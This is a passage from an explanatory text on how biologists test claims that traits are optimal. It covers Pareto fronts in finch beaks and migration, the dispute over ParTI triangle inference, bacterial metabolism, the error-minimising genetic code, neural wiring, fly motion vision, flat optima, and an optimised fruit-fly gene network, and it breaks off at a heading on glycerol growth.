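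A weighted sum can also miss part of the front. If seeds have weight *w* and insects 1 − *w*, beak A scores 1 + 9*w*, B scores 4 + *w* and D scores 10 − 9*w*. B beats A only if *w* is below 0.375 and beats D only if *w* is above 0.6, so no weights make B the best. This happens because the front bends inwards at B, which gets 5 seeds and 4 insects, while a straight line from A to D would pass through 5 seeds and 6 insects.

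B could still have the highest fitness. If the bird needs seeds to survive the winter and insects to feed its chicks, its fitness may depend on the product of the two rates, which is 20 for B and 10 for both A and D. A biologist who tried to infer the weights from beak B would find that none fitted, and might wrongly conclude that selection had not favoured these two tasks.

Being on the front is weaker evidence than matching a single predicted optimum, because adding an objective usually puts more options on the front, and with enough objectives almost any trait is on it. For example, if C were the best beak for preening, no other beak would dominate it once preening was added as an objective.

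### Time and energy on migration

In most field tests on migrating birds, researchers asked whether the birds were minimising time or energy. *Pareto front analysis of flight time and energy use in long distance bird migration* (Vrugt and colleagues, 2007) instead treated the two as competing objectives and analysed the Pareto front between them.

The formulas for departure loads give a simple front of this kind. Suppose a bird takes two days to settle at each new stopover and uses fuel equal to 2% of its lean mass in doing so, then gains fuel equal to 5% of its lean mass a day. If we ignore flight time, the fastest journey requires a fuel load of 38% of lean mass, and the journey that uses the least energy per kilometre requires 17%.

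| Fuel load at departure | Extra time compared with the fastest journey | Extra energy compared with the cheapest journey |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 12% | 0% |
| 25% | 3% | 2% |
| 38% | 0% | 7% |
| 50% | 1% | 13% |

Every load from 17% to 38% is on the front, because within that range more fuel saves time but uses more energy. A load of 50% takes more time and more energy than one of 38%, so no mixture of the two objectives explains it. A biologist who found such a load would have to look for another objective, such as insurance against poor feeding ahead, or for a mistake in the constraints. Because this front bends outwards, an intermediate load can be close to the best for both objectives. A bird that leaves with a load of 25% is within 3% of the minimum time and 2% of the minimum energy use, so calling it a time-minimiser or an energy-minimiser would be misleading.

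### Lines and triangles

In these examples the biologist knew the objectives and could calculate how well each option served them. In *Evolutionary Trade-Offs, Pareto Optimality, and the Geometry of Phenotype Space* (2012), Shoval, Sheftel and colleagues proposed a way to infer the objectives from the traits alone. They represent each species as a point in a space with one axis per trait. They assume that each task has one best combination of traits, which they call its archetype, and that performance at the task falls with distance from the archetype.

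Suppose there are two tasks, with archetypes 10 units apart on a horizontal line. A species 4 units along the line and 3 units above it is 5 units from the first archetype and about 6.7 from the second. If it evolved straight down to the line, it would be 4 units from the first and 6 from the second, and so better at both tasks. Any species off the line could improve in the same way, so the front is the straight segment between the archetypes.

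With three tasks, the front is a triangle with an archetype at each corner, because for any point outside the triangle, the nearest point of the triangle is closer to all three corners. This holds however many traits the biologist measures, so data on 20 traits should lie on a flat triangle if there are only three tasks. With four tasks, the front is a tetrahedron.

The traits of a species on the front are a weighted average of those of the archetypes. The weight on each archetype is proportional to how much better performance at its task raises fitness, multiplied by how steeply performance falls with the squared distance from the archetype. A species near a corner therefore lives where that corner's task matters a lot to fitness, or where small departures from the archetype greatly reduce performance. Biologists infer the tasks by counting the corners and looking at how the species near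 each one live.

Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Rampant False Detection of Adaptive Phenotypic Optimization by ParTI-Based Pareto Front Inference*, list six assumptions behind this argument. The table gives these six and a seventh, that the tasks compete for the same traits.

| Assumption | What can happen if it is false |
|---|---|
| Each task has a single best phenotype | If a whole region is equally good, the front usually runs to the part of it nearest the other archetypes |
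| Performance falls with distance from the archetype | The front can have another shape; if distance means something different for each task, its edges curve |
| The effect of a trait on performance is the same in every environment | The corners move from one environment to another |
| Fitness rises with performance at every task | Selection may favour a phenotype outside the triangle |
| Each species has reached the best phenotype for its environment | Species lie outside the triangle |
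| The sample covers a wide enough range of environments | The species fill only part of the triangle, and the corners of the data are not the archetypes |
| The tasks compete for the same traits | One phenotype can be best at everything, or the traits vary independently |

Shoval and colleagues calculated how much the edges would curve. For 100,000 random pairs of distance measures, the front deviated from a straight line by about 7% on average. With a wider range of measures, the average rose to 21%. The corners usually stayed sharp.

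The inferred tasks also depend on how researchers scale the data. When Shoval and colleagues plotted the relative sizes of rodents' molars, the species fell along a line from plant-eaters to meat-eaters, with omnivores in between. The absolute sizes also fell along a line, but position on that line mainly reflected body size and did not follow diet.

### Reading tasks from the beaks of finches

Darwin's ground finches of the Galápagos Islands are one of the paper's main examples. Peter Grant and colleagues had measured the wing, lower leg, and beak length, depth and width in six species. Each data point was the average for one species on one island. Two combinations of the five measurements accounted for 99% of the variation. The first, mostly overall size, accounted for 92.6%, and the second, mostly beak shape, for 6.4%.

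On a graph of these two combinations, the points roughly filled a triangle. To measure the fit, Shoval and colleagues divided the area of the smallest triangle around the points by the area of the smallest convex shape containing them. This ratio, called the t-ratio, is 1 for a perfect triangle and was 1.07 for the finches. They also generated 10,000 random data sets by drawing each point's two coordinates independently from the real values. All of them had a higher t-ratio, which gives *P* < 0.0001.

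The large ground finch, which eats large, hard seeds, was at one corner. The small ground finch, which eats small seeds, was at another, and the cactus finch, which feeds on cactus nectar and pollen when it can, was at the third. Shoval and colleagues inferred that the three tasks were crushing hard seeds, crushing soft ones and probing for nectar and insects.

Biologists already knew these diets, so naming the tasks was an interpretation, not a prediction. The theory predicts that species between the corners have mixed diets, and they mostly do. The medium ground finch eats a wide range of seeds, and the large cactus finch eats both nectar and large seeds. But the sharp-beaked ground finch, another intermediate species, sometimes drinks the blood of seabirds, which is not a mixture of the three tasks.

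The evidence from bats was weaker. The body mass and wing shape of 108 species formed a triangle with a t-ratio of 1.13 (*P* < 0.03), but the significance depended partly on one extreme species. Shoval and colleagues argued that the corner near this species was real because the four species closest to it all hunt insects high in the air, which is rare among the other bats. But these four belong to the same family, so they may have inherited both their wings and their habits from a common ancestor.

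### Triangles without selection

Edelaar's main point in *Comment on "Evolutionary trade-offs, Pareto optimality, and the geometry of phenotype space"* (2013) was that the random data sets treated every data point as independent. Related species resemble each other because they share ancestors, so counting them separately exaggerates the evidence. The finch data came from only six species, so they contained at most six independent points.

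In their *Response to comment* (2013), Shoval and colleagues reported new tests that they said removed the problem. For the finches, they shuffled the original five measurements and found that two dimensions described the shuffled data less well than the real data. Sun and Zhang replied that almost any biological data would pass this test, because traits are usually correlated. Large birds, for example, tend to have long wings and long legs whether or not their beaks are good compromises.

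Sun and Zhang then measured how often the method finds a front where there is none. They simulated traits that changed at random, without selection, and analysed them with ParTI, a program Shoval's group developed to look for triangles and similar shapes. A sound test should give a false positive about 5% of the time.

| Simulated data | Share of data sets with a significant front |
|---|---|
| 100 species on a random family tree | 75% |
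| 100 species all equally related | 0% |
| Three populations with a history like that of humans | More than 95% |
| 1,000 unrelated individuals, analysed once | 4% |
| The same, keeping the best of 40 analyses | 81% |

Relatedness can produce a triangle. If three groups of species separated long ago and each drifted in its own direction, the data form three clusters, and a band stretched around them is roughly a triangle. Shuffling the traits breaks up the clusters, so the real data look unusually triangular by comparison.

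Even the tasks inferred from the corners can be spurious. Sun and Zhang gave the simulated species 100 random yes-or-no features and looked for any that were unusually common near one corner. In 72 of the 75 data sets with a false front, every corner had at least one such feature of its own. A biologist could have used these features to name a task for each corner, although the simulations contained no tasks.

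Mikami and Iwasaki (2021), in *The flipping t-ratio test*, designed a test that accounts for the family tree by comparing the real triangle with random data sets that preserve the differences between related lineages. They found no significant front in the finches, in the body mass and lifespan of mammals, or in the shells of ammonites, an extinct group of marine molluscs.

### The corrected test and the ammonites

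Members of Shoval's group called the criticisms baseless. Adler, Tendler and colleagues (2022) objected in *Controls for Phylogeny and Robust Analysis in Pareto Task Inference* that the flipping test creates extreme trait values, sometimes ten or more times beyond the original range. This objection is reasonable, because a few distant points can make the outline of any data set look like a triangle, so a real triangle would no longer stand out.

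Adler and colleagues' alternative, SibSwap, swaps trait values only between species that share an immediate ancestor. If a triangle results from old differences between large groups, these swaps barely change it and the test gives a high *P* value. The real triangles were significantly better than the shuffled ones for both the ammonites (*P* = 0.012) and the mammals (*P* = 0.024). They reported no such result for the finches, so the best-known triangle has less support than the other two.

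*Tetrapod sperm length evolution in relation to body mass* (2024) makes the test stricter by repeating it at different depths in a tree of 1,345 four-limbed animals. At the shallowest level, the test swaps values only between species that share an ancestor from the last 20 million years. At about 255 million years, it can swap values between any two mammals.

The ammonites' recovery from two mass extinctions also provides evidence that does not depend on shuffling. Only five genera survived the extinction 359 million years ago, and only two survived the one 252 million years ago. Each time, the survivors' descendants spread out to fill statistically the same triangle. Random drift from so few survivors would be unlikely to do this twice. But the triangle could also mark the limits of how a shell can grow, and Shoval and colleagues accept that physical or developmental constraints can produce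 similar patterns.

The two groups also disagree about yeast. Sun and Zhang found a significant triangle in the gene activity of 1,484 strains, each missing a different gene, although selection had had no chance to optimise these strains. They found almost the same triangle in repeated measurements of the normal strain. Adler and colleagues reply that the normal yeast may have been adjusting to slight differences in growing conditions, using responses that selection had shaped. They add that the 703 strains whose gene activity differed clearly from normal formed no significant triangle (*P* = 0.64). Their explanation of the repeated measurements is possible, but if a triangle within a single strain can be attributed to adaptation, it is hard to find data that could refute the method.

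Biologists still use the approach. *ParTIpy* (2026) introduces a new version of the software for large data sets and states that the method assumes evolution drives organisms towards the front. A triangle found this way can suggest which tasks to investigate, but it cannot be evidence for that assumption.

Measuring performance directly would be a better test. Shoval and colleagues say that the theory would be refuted in a particular case if a species in the middle of the front performed a task better than the supposed specialist, or if a mutant performed every task better than existing types. Testing this in the finches would mean timing birds of each species as they cracked seeds and probed flowers.

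### Bacteria close to a front

For bacteria, researchers can calculate performance from a model of metabolism. The 2007 comparison of objectives for *E. coli* found that no single objective best predicted the fluxes in all conditions. In *Multidimensional Optimality of Microbial Metabolism*, Schuetz, Zamboni and colleagues (2012) asked whether the bacteria were instead at different points on one Pareto front.

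The researchers started with 54 objectives and 44 sets of fluxes measured in *E. coli*. Five objectives matched the measurements in at least some conditions, so the researchers computed the Pareto front for every pair and every group of three. No pair described all the data adequately. The best group of three was high growth per unit of food, high ATP production per unit of food, and low total flux, which saves enzymes.

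All 44 sets of fluxes were within 0.025 of this front, on axes that run from 0 to 1. Cultures with oxygen and plenty of glucose clustered together, while those with scarce glucose were spread between the best point for growth and the best point for ATP, depending on how fast they were growing.

Schuetz and colleagues chose the three objectives because they fitted these 44 measurements, and it is easier to be near a front with three objectives than one with two. Two comparisons make the result more convincing. Random sets of fluxes that obeyed the same chemical constraints were much farther from the front on average (*P* < 5 × 10⁻¹⁶), so obeying the constraints was not enough to put fluxes near it. Eight other species of bacteria, whose data were not used to choose the objectives, were also close to the front.

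The bacteria were still slightly below the front, which Schuetz and colleagues explained by the burden of readjusting to new conditions. Just below the front, a cell can arrange its metabolism in many ways that are almost equally good. For example, the flux through one enzyme could range from 3 to 11 millimoles per gram of cells per hour, yet the measured values clustered in a small part of that range. The researchers calculated how much the fluxes would have to change, on average, when a cell moved between five conditions, and found that the changes were significantly smaller starting from the measured fluxes than from the optimal ones.

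The researchers had proposed this explanation after finding the gap, and their calculation used the same *E. coli* data. In effect, it added a fourth objective to explain what the first three did not. But they then tested the explanation on other bacteria. Earlier researchers had grown *E. coli* for 1,000 generations on alternating glucose and acetate, and the population had split into two types. One grew more slowly on glucose than the other but switched to acetate more quickly. If readjustment matters, the fast switchers should use similar fluxes on both foods.

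Schuetz and colleagues measured the fluxes of 15 randomly chosen clones, and the prediction was correct. The fast switchers needed smaller changes in flux between glucose and acetate (*P* < 0.009), while the slow switchers needed larger ones than their ancestor. The two types did not differ significantly in the changes they needed to move from glucose to conditions that had not been part of the experiment.

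This is good evidence that selection for quick switching can reduce the amount of readjustment. It is weaker evidence that readjustment explains the gap below the front, because the fast switchers had also moved closer to the front. Since they improved in both switching speed and closeness to the front, their ancestor had not been at the best compromise between the two, at least for glucose and acetate. A stronger test would compare bacteria kept in constant conditions with bacteria from the same ancestor kept in changing ones. If the need to readjust causes the gap, the gap should shrink in constant conditions and persist in changing ones.

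## How close to the optimum a trait must be to count as evidence

The reaction rates in *E. coli* were close to a Pareto front, which was informative mainly because random rates that obeyed the same chemical constraints were much farther away. A high score means little without such a comparison. Suppose a bird's wing produces 97% of the greatest possible lift. If almost any wing of that size would produce 96%, selection for lift may have had nothing to do with its shape, but if most would produce 30%, the high score needs an explanation.

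Bialek makes this point in answer to Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who had criticised biologists for finding adaptations everywhere. He argues that biologists must identify a hard problem that the organism solves, because if random mechanisms solve a problem well, the claim that organisms maximise their performance at it predicts very little.

Biologists measure how close a trait is to the optimum in two ways. They compare its performance with a physical limit, which is the best that physics allows with the resources available, such as the number of photons that enter an eye. They also compare it with the distribution of scores that alternative designs would get, by calculating the fraction of those designs that would do at least as well. A trait can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and the second measure depends on which designs the biologist counts as alternatives.

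### One genetic code in a million

To make a protein, a cell reads a strand of RNA three letters at a time. RNA's four letters can form 64 triplets, called codons. In the standard genetic code, which almost all organisms share, 61 codons stand for the 20 amino acids that proteins are made of, and the other three mark the end of the protein. If the cell misreads a letter, it may insert the wrong amino acid. The protein is more likely to work if that amino acid is chemically similar to the right one.

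Marquez, Smit and Knight (2005), in *Do universal codon-usage patterns minimize the effects of mutation and translation error?*, define a code's error value as the sum of the differences in amino-acid properties over every change of a single letter. The property is usually polarity, roughly how readily an amino acid mixes with water. On a common scale, aspartate (codon GAU) has a polarity of 13.0. Misreading the last letter as A gives glutamate, at 12.5, while misreading the middle letter as U gives valine, at 5.6. If each error is scored as the square of the difference, the first scores 0.25 and the second about 55.

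Earlier researchers had found that the genetic code keeps the effects of errors small, but they assumed that all errors were equally likely. Cells confuse some letters more easily than others and misread some codon positions more often, so Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, used reported misreading rates to give more weight to common errors. With these weights, only one in every million random codes kept the effects of errors smaller than the real code does.

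According to *Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code* (2023), Freeland and Hurst made their random codes by keeping the real code's blocks, the sets of codons that share an amino acid, and shuffling only which amino acid each block stood for. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to assign 20 amino acids to 20 blocks. *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand* puts the number of possible codes without this restriction at about 10⁸⁴.

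Keeping the blocks makes the test stricter in one respect. Codons in the same block usually differ only in the last letter, so many errors are harmless in all the shuffled codes too, and this gives the real code no advantage over them. But the comparison cannot show whether selection produced the blocks. "Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code" also objects that a few organisms have non-standard codes that do not fit the restriction, so the blocks cannot be completely fixed.

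A code can also be one in a million and still be far from the best. If one shuffled code in a million is better than the standard code, about 2.4 trillion are. If the codes' scores followed a bell curve, the standard code would be about 4.8 standard deviations better than average and the best code about 8.9, which would put the standard code a little over halfway from the average to the best. *Evolution of the genetic code* (2007) reports that a series of simple swaps between pairs of amino acids would improve the standard code.

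The genetic code may have stopped improving because further changes became too harmful. Francis Crick proposed that once cells depended on many proteins, giving a codon a new meaning would have altered too many of them at once. A biologist who accepts this should compare the code with codes that early cells could have reached, not with every mathematically possible code.

The weights given to different errors are another weak point. *On the efficiency of the genetic code after frameshift mutations* (2018) also found that the code outperforms more than 99.99% of a million random codes, but describes Freeland and Hurst's estimates of misreading as rather crude. The misreading rates may also be partly a result of the code. Cells can tolerate frequent misreading of a codon's last letter because mistakes there usually do little damage, so a code could seem well matched to the error rates because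 those rates had adjusted to the code.

Even if the one-in-a-million figure is right, it only rules out the code having been drawn at random from the shuffled codes. Novozhilov and Koonin (2009), in *Exceptional error minimization in putative primordial genetic codes*, describe the code as highly but not optimally robust, and note that researchers have interpreted this robustness both as a result of selection against errors and as a by-product of other forces. For example, early codes may have had fewer amino acids. If each new amino acid took over some of the codons of a chemically similar one, similar amino acids would have ended up with similar codons even without selection against errors.

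The error hypothesis also predicts that, for the many amino acids with several codons, cells will favour the codons whose misreadings are least harmful. Marquez and colleagues found that codon use in nearly 900 species does not minimise the effects of misreading. This does not refute the hypothesis, since selection for a safer codon in one gene is much weaker than selection for a safer code, which affects every protein. But it leaves a single code, which living things inherited from a common ancestor, as the best evidence for the hypothesis.

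### Wiring in worms and monkeys

Nerve fibres take up space and use energy, so an animal might benefit from having its neurons in the positions that require the least fibre. The worm *C. elegans* is well suited to testing this because biologists have mapped almost all the connections between its roughly 300 neurons. In the 1990s Christopher Cherniak studied the order of 11 clusters of neurons along the worm's body. He reported that, of about 40 million possible orders, the real one required the least fibre.

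In 2006 Beth Chen, David Hall and Dmitri Chklovskii calculated the positions of 279 neurons that would minimise wiring, given the neurons' connections to one another and to the worm's muscles and sense organs. Most neurons were close to their predicted positions, but some were far away. They concluded that saving wire was an important factor in the layout, and suggested that the exceptions had other functions, such as guiding the growth of other fibres.

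Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006) reached a different conclusion in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*. They kept every connection but had a computer swap the positions of the neurons, three at a time, to look for layouts with less wire. It found a layout with 48% less wire for 277 of the worm's neurons, and one with 32% less for 95 areas of the macaque monkey's cortex, the outer layer of the brain. Swapping a large area with a small one would push their neighbours out of place, so the researchers also tried swapping only areas of nearly equal size, which still saved 12.5%.

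The two findings about the worm are compatible, because a few long wires can account for much of the total. Suppose nine of ten wires are 0.1 millimetres long, the shortest they can be, and the tenth is 1 millimetre long but could also be 0.1. Nine-tenths of the wires are optimal, but the total could fall from 1.9 millimetres to 1.0, a saving of 47%. The studies also had different constraints. Kaiser and Hilgetag left out the connections to sense organs, which help hold neurons in place, and measured wire in straight lines between cell bodies. They argue that including the missing connections could not plausibly reduce the saving from nearly half to nothing.

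The two yardsticks give very different results for the macaque cortex. When Kaiser and Hilgetag rearranged the areas at random, every layout they sampled needed at least 14% more wire than the real one. But when they swapped just two areas of the real cortex, 29% of the possible swaps saved wire. A random rearrangement moves nearly everything, so it almost never produces these small improvements. Taken alone, the random layouts might suggest that the cortex is optimal, and the 32% saving might suggest that wire hardly mattered. The results make more sense if selection kept wire fairly short but did not minimise it.

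The number of components matters too. For 11 areas at the front of the macaque's brain, Kaiser and Hilgetag confirmed an earlier finding that the real layout was the best. For 18 areas in the same region, they found that rearrangement could save 10% of the wire. More components allow more ways to save wire, so a layout that is optimal for a few large parts may not be optimal for many small ones. The result for the whole cortex also seems to hold in people. *Nonoptimal component placement of the human connectome supports variable brain dynamics* (2023) reports that rearranging brain regions would save wire in all 280 people studied.

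Kaiser and Hilgetag suggested that animals have long fibres because these reduce the number of steps a signal takes to cross the brain. Each step adds delay and noise. When they rebuilt the animals' neural networks using only the shortest possible connections, the networks needed up to 90% less wiring, but signals took significantly more steps. They then placed each real network on a scale from 0, for the fewest steps a network of its size could have, to 1, for the most. The real networks were close to 0.

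Random networks with the same number of connections also came close to the shortest possible paths, scoring 0.021 for the worm and 0.011 for the macaque. A few random shortcuts bring most of a network within a few steps, so a low score is very weak evidence that selection favoured short paths. It is more convincing that selection favoured a compromise between short paths and little wire, since the real networks have fewer steps than the ones with minimal wire. Researchers could test this by looking for networks with the worm's amount of wire and fewer steps. If such networks are very hard to find, the worm is close to a Pareto front for wire and steps.

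### A fly's neuron near the physical limit

Blowflies have a neuron called H1 that responds when the whole scene moves. Bialek and Rob de Ruyter van Steveninck showed a fly patterns that jumped by either 0.12 or 0.24 degrees. They could identify the size of a single jump about 75% of the time from the brief burst of electrical pulses H1 produced in response. H1's pulses can therefore be used to distinguish movements that differ by 0.12 degrees, about a tenth of the angle between neighbouring receptors in the eye.

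This sounds remarkable, but microscopists routinely track particles with a precision much finer than the blur in their images. To find out how well the fly does, Bialek estimated how well any device could do with the same light. If a pattern with contrast *C* moves by an angle *θ*, and the eye's optics blur the image over an angle *φ*, the brightness at each receptor changes by about *Cθ*/*φ*. In a time *τ*, a receptor that catches *R* photons per second counts about *Rτ* of them, and the count varies by chance by a fraction 1/√(*Rτ*). Squaring the ratio of signal to noise and adding up over *N* receptors gives

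(signal/noise)² ≈ *N*(*θ*/*φ*)²*C*²*Rτ*

In the experiment, *C* was about 0.1 and each receptor caught about 10,000 photons per second, or 100 in 10 milliseconds, with a chance variation of 10%. A single receptor could therefore only just detect a movement as large as the blur, about 1.2 degrees. H1 combines signals from about 1,000 receptors, which improves the precision by a factor of √1,000, or about 32, and reduces the smallest detectable movement to about 0.04 degrees.

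By this rough estimate, the neuron is three times worse than the limit. Using the receptors' measured noise instead of ideal photon counting, Bialek puts it within a factor of two of the limit for about the first 30 milliseconds of the response. The limit falls only with the square root of the number of photons, so a factor of two is equivalent to wasting three-quarters of the light. The fly could do better, but it is much closer to the limit than to the precision of a single receptor. To get this close, its brain has to combine a thousand noisy signals in nearly the right way, which is hard to explain if precise motion vision did not help its ancestors.

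The physical limit also helps to explain a peculiar mistake. When a pattern moves past the eye, its velocity is the rate at which the brightness at one point changes over time, divided by how steeply the brightness changes across space (with a minus sign). But when the pattern is faint, this means dividing by a small and noisy number, which can produce enormous errors. In simplified form, the best estimate of velocity is

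*v* = −⟨*I*ₜ*I*ₓ⟩/(*A* + ⟨*I*ₓ²⟩)

Here *I*ₜ and *I*ₓ are the changes in brightness over time and across space, the angle brackets mean an average over the receptors, and *A* is a constant that depends on the scenes and movements the fly usually encounters. When the changes across space are large, *A* hardly matters and the estimate is correct. When they are small, *A* dominates the denominator, so the estimate is too low, and doubling the contrast roughly quadruples the estimate.

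Since the 1950s, biologists have described insect motion vision with a model that makes this mistake at every contrast. Whether the mistake is optimal for a fly depends on what flies see. Researchers therefore built a 187-pixel camera that imitates a fly's eye and carried it through the woods while sensors measured how it turned. For most of what the camera recorded, the best estimate of local motion contained the same kind of mistake that insects make.

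A prediction this specific can be better evidence than a high score, because an animal that was merely good at judging motion would have no particular reason to make that mistake. Bialek says the prediction still has to be compared in detail with the responses of the fly's neurons.

### Estimating how strongly a trait is optimised

In *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems* (2021), Wiktor Młynarski and colleagues turned the comparison with alternatives into a statistical test. They give each possible setting *θ* of an organism's parameters a probability that rises with its utility *U*, the score for the proposed objective:

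probability of *θ* ∝ e^(*βU*(*θ*))

The number *β* measures how strongly the settings concentrate near the optimum. If *β* is zero, every setting is equally likely, whatever its utility. If *β* is very large, almost all the probability is at the optimum. The researchers estimate *β* from data and test whether it could be zero, so a biologist does not have to decide in advance how close to the optimum is close enough.

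Suppose a neuron can have 100 settings, of which 10 work well (utility 1) and 90 work badly (utility 0). A biologist examines 20 animals and finds that 8 have a good setting. If *β* were zero, meaning that utility had no effect on the settings, only about 2 animals should have a good one, and the chance of finding 8 or more would be about 0.0004. The best-fitting *β* is 1.8. At that value, the good settings have a total weight of 10e^1.8, or about 60, against 90 for the bad ones, so 40% of animals are expected to have a good setting. The biologist can conclude that the settings are related to utility, even though most of the animals are not at the optimum.

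If 90 of the 100 settings had worked well, all 20 animals would by chance have had a good setting about 12% of the time. The biologist could not then have rejected a *β* of zero, even though every animal had the highest possible score.

The test has the same problems as the comparisons it formalises. As with the finches, close relatives are not independent observations, and the estimate depends on which settings are considered possible. A positive *β* is also consistent with selection for an objective other than the proposed utility, if that objective favours the same settings.

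Bialek derives the same formula another way. He considers a population whose members vary as much as possible while keeping a given average performance, and shows that their parameters follow this distribution, with 1/*T* in place of *β*. The "temperature" *T* is high when individuals vary a lot and low when they are all close to the optimum.

### Flat optima

Some biologists have taken variation as evidence against optimality. They argue that if selection had tuned the strength of every connection in a nervous system, individuals should be nearly identical, but connection strengths and the numbers of many proteins differ widely between healthy animals. In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) reply that this argument assumes a sharp optimum, where a small change in any parameter greatly reduces performance. Many optima are nearly flat in some directions,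 so parameters can vary in those directions with little loss of performance.

Suppose that a neuron's performance depends on the numbers of two kinds of ion channel, the pores that let charged particles through its membrane. If the numbers are *a* and *b* per cent above their best values, the percentage of performance lost is

loss = 0.05(*a* + *b*)² + 0.0005(*a* − *b*)²

Increasing both kinds of channel by 10% reduces performance by 20%. Increasing one by 10% and reducing the other by 10% lowers it by only 0.2%, because the changes almost cancel out. A biologist who counted only one kind would find that its number varied widely and might conclude that nothing controlled it, but counting both would show that when one is high, the other is low.

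When a model has many parameters, researchers find such combinations using the Hessian, a table of how sharply performance curves down from its peak when parameters change alone or in pairs. From it they can calculate combinations that affect performance independently, and the stiffness (eigenvalue) of each. Performance falls quickly along a stiff combination and slowly along a soft one. In the example, the sum of *a* and *b* is stiff and the difference is soft.

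Bauer and colleagues calculated the Hessian for a model of three types of neuron that produce a rhythm in a crab's nervous system. The model has 20 parameters for the numbers of different channels. The stiffest combination of these parameters was about 10¹⁰ times as stiff as the softest. Because the loss rises with the square of the distance from the optimum, the softest combination could vary about 100,000 times as much as the stiffest for the same loss.

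The distribution with temperature *T* gives a simple rule for how much variation to expect. If a combination *x* has stiffness *λ*, the loss is *λx*²/2 and the variance of *x* is *T*/*λ*. The average loss from each combination is therefore

*λ*(*T*/*λ*)/2 = *T*/2

Soft combinations vary more than stiff ones, but the variation in each lowers performance by the same amount on average, because the stiffness cancels out. If many combinations are very soft, a population can vary a great deal and still be very close to optimal.

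The light receptors in the eye are the clearest example. In flies they form a regular lattice, but in the human retina their arrangement is irregular and differs from person to person. A regular array captures more information about a scene, as expected. But when Bauer and colleagues placed 1,141 simulated receptors completely at random, the array captured only a few per cent less information than a regular one over a wide range of noise levels. Random arrangements that keep receptors from crowding together, as real ones do, lose even less.

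Human eyes can therefore be nearly optimal even though their receptors are irregularly arranged. The theory can also explain why insect eyes are orderly. In a compound eye, the spacing of the receptors also sets the width of the lenses, so an irregular array would make some lenses wider than Barlow's optimum and others narrower, and the image would be less sharp. However, the researchers knew about this difference between human and insect eyes before they did the calculation.

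Flatness makes optimality compatible with variation but harder to test. If a random array captures nearly as much information as the best one, the positions of the receptors in the human retina are almost no evidence about whether selection favoured information. A retina shaped by some other objective, or by none, could be just as close to the maximum. Stiff combinations provide better evidence. In the ion-channel example, a useful test is whether *a* + *b* is close to its predicted value, since a wide range of *a* − *b* would fit almost any objective if that combination is soft for all of them. If a second objective is stiff where the first is soft, measuring that combination could distinguish the two objectives.

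A loss of performance that looks trivial to a physicist may still be large enough for selection to act on. In a population of a million, selection can outweigh chance even when a variant's fitness advantage is only 0.01%. If losing a few per cent of the information reduced fitness by even a hundredth of that percentage, selection could still favour more regular retinas. Explaining the disorder also requires knowing how much fitness depends on the information and how much of a burden it would be to control the receptors' positions. Bauer and colleagues allow for this when they interpret *T* as the burden of controlling the parameters relative to the gain in fitness.

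The flatness of a peak can depend on the task as well as on how many parameters the system has. Bauer and colleagues also trained an artificial neural network with about 270,000 parameters to sort images into ten categories, and it developed many soft combinations as it learned. When they assigned the images to categories at random, the network still learned the assignments perfectly but developed fewer of the softest combinations.

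### Deriving a gene network

The optimality models of the eye and the crow had one or two adjustable quantities. Sokolowski, Gregor and colleagues (2023), in *Deriving a genetic regulatory network from an optimization principle*, tried the approach on a network with more than 50. About two hours after fertilisation, a fruit fly embryo uses four "gap genes" to set where each part of the body will develop. The genes are active at different levels along the embryo's length. They switch one another on and off and respond to three signals from the mother, which are strongest in different parts of the embryo.

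The objective was positional information, which measures how precisely a cell nucleus's position can be inferred from the local activity of the four genes. It is measured in bits, each of which halves the range of possible positions. The model has 70 nuclei in a row, so perfect knowledge of position would take about 6 bits, but chance variation in the numbers of molecules makes this unattainable. Sokolowski and colleagues fixed the maximum rates at which the embryo makes molecules, and the profiles of the mother's signals, at measured or estimated values. They then used a computer to adjust the other parameters, such as how strongly each gene affects the others, to maximise positional information.

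The optimised network that best matched the real fly had 4.2 bits of information, compared with 4.2 to 4.3 bits measured in embryos. It also had nearly the right activity pattern for each gene and most of the right interactions between genes, including strong mutual suppression between two pairs. When the researchers instead fitted the parameters to the measured average pattern from random starting points, the resulting networks had less information and matched the pattern less well, because the search kept getting stuck in poor solutions. Starting the fit from the optimised network hardly improved its match to the pattern.

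The fly's network does well by both measures. Most of about 1.6 million random networks formed no pattern, and the researchers estimated the chance of one reaching 4 bits of positional information at far below one in a million. None of more than a thousand optimisation runs produced a network above 5 bits. A random network would almost never perform as well as the fly's, so positional information is a hard objective to do well on, unlike the number of steps in a nervous system.

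But the optimum closest to the fly's network is only one of many local optima with about the same information, some of which have different patterns. To find it, the researchers first steered the search towards the real pattern, then removed the steering to check that the result was still an optimum. Unsteered searches repeatedly found networks with a similar overall layout, so the match does not depend entirely on the steering. Still, a biologist who knew only the objective and the constraints could not have predicted which optimum a fruit fly would have.

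Changing the model and optimising it again gives more discriminating tests. With one or two gap genes, no network reached 4 bits, even with the same total number of molecules. With three, some did, but each had places where the error in position rose above 5 to 10% of the embryo's length. Networks with four genes had no such defects, and adding a fifth gene helped little. The researchers also optimised how quickly the genes' products spread between nuclei, and the best rates were around those measured in real embryos. Faster spreading blurred the differences between neighbouring nuclei, while slower spreading averaged out less noise.

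Related species of fly could provide a further test. Early experiments suggest that some have similar patterns of gap-gene activity but with regions shifted or exchanged, as in some of the other optima. If detailed measurements matched those optima, positional information would explain what the species have in common, while the optimum each one reached would depend on its history. If all the species had the same optimum, selection probably favoured something besides positional information.

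## Testing a predicted optimum by evolving organisms in the laboratory

When a fruit fly's trait is far from its predicted optimum, a biologist cannot easily tell whether the model is wrong or the trait evolved under different conditions, because nobody recorded the conditions in which the fly's ancestors evolved. Bacteria and viruses reproduce fast enough to remove some of this uncertainty. An experimenter can choose the conditions, calculate which trait should do best in them, and let a population evolve for hundreds of generations to see whether it acquires that trait. The new conditions change which option is best, as the motorised knee braces did in the walking experiments, but here the population has to reach it through selection among mutants.

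A laboratory evolution experiment tests whether a model has the right costs, benefits and constraints. It does not show what selection favoured in the wild, because the experimenter decides what to select for. Feist and Palsson describe the objectives in these experiments as "man-made".

### Growth on glycerol

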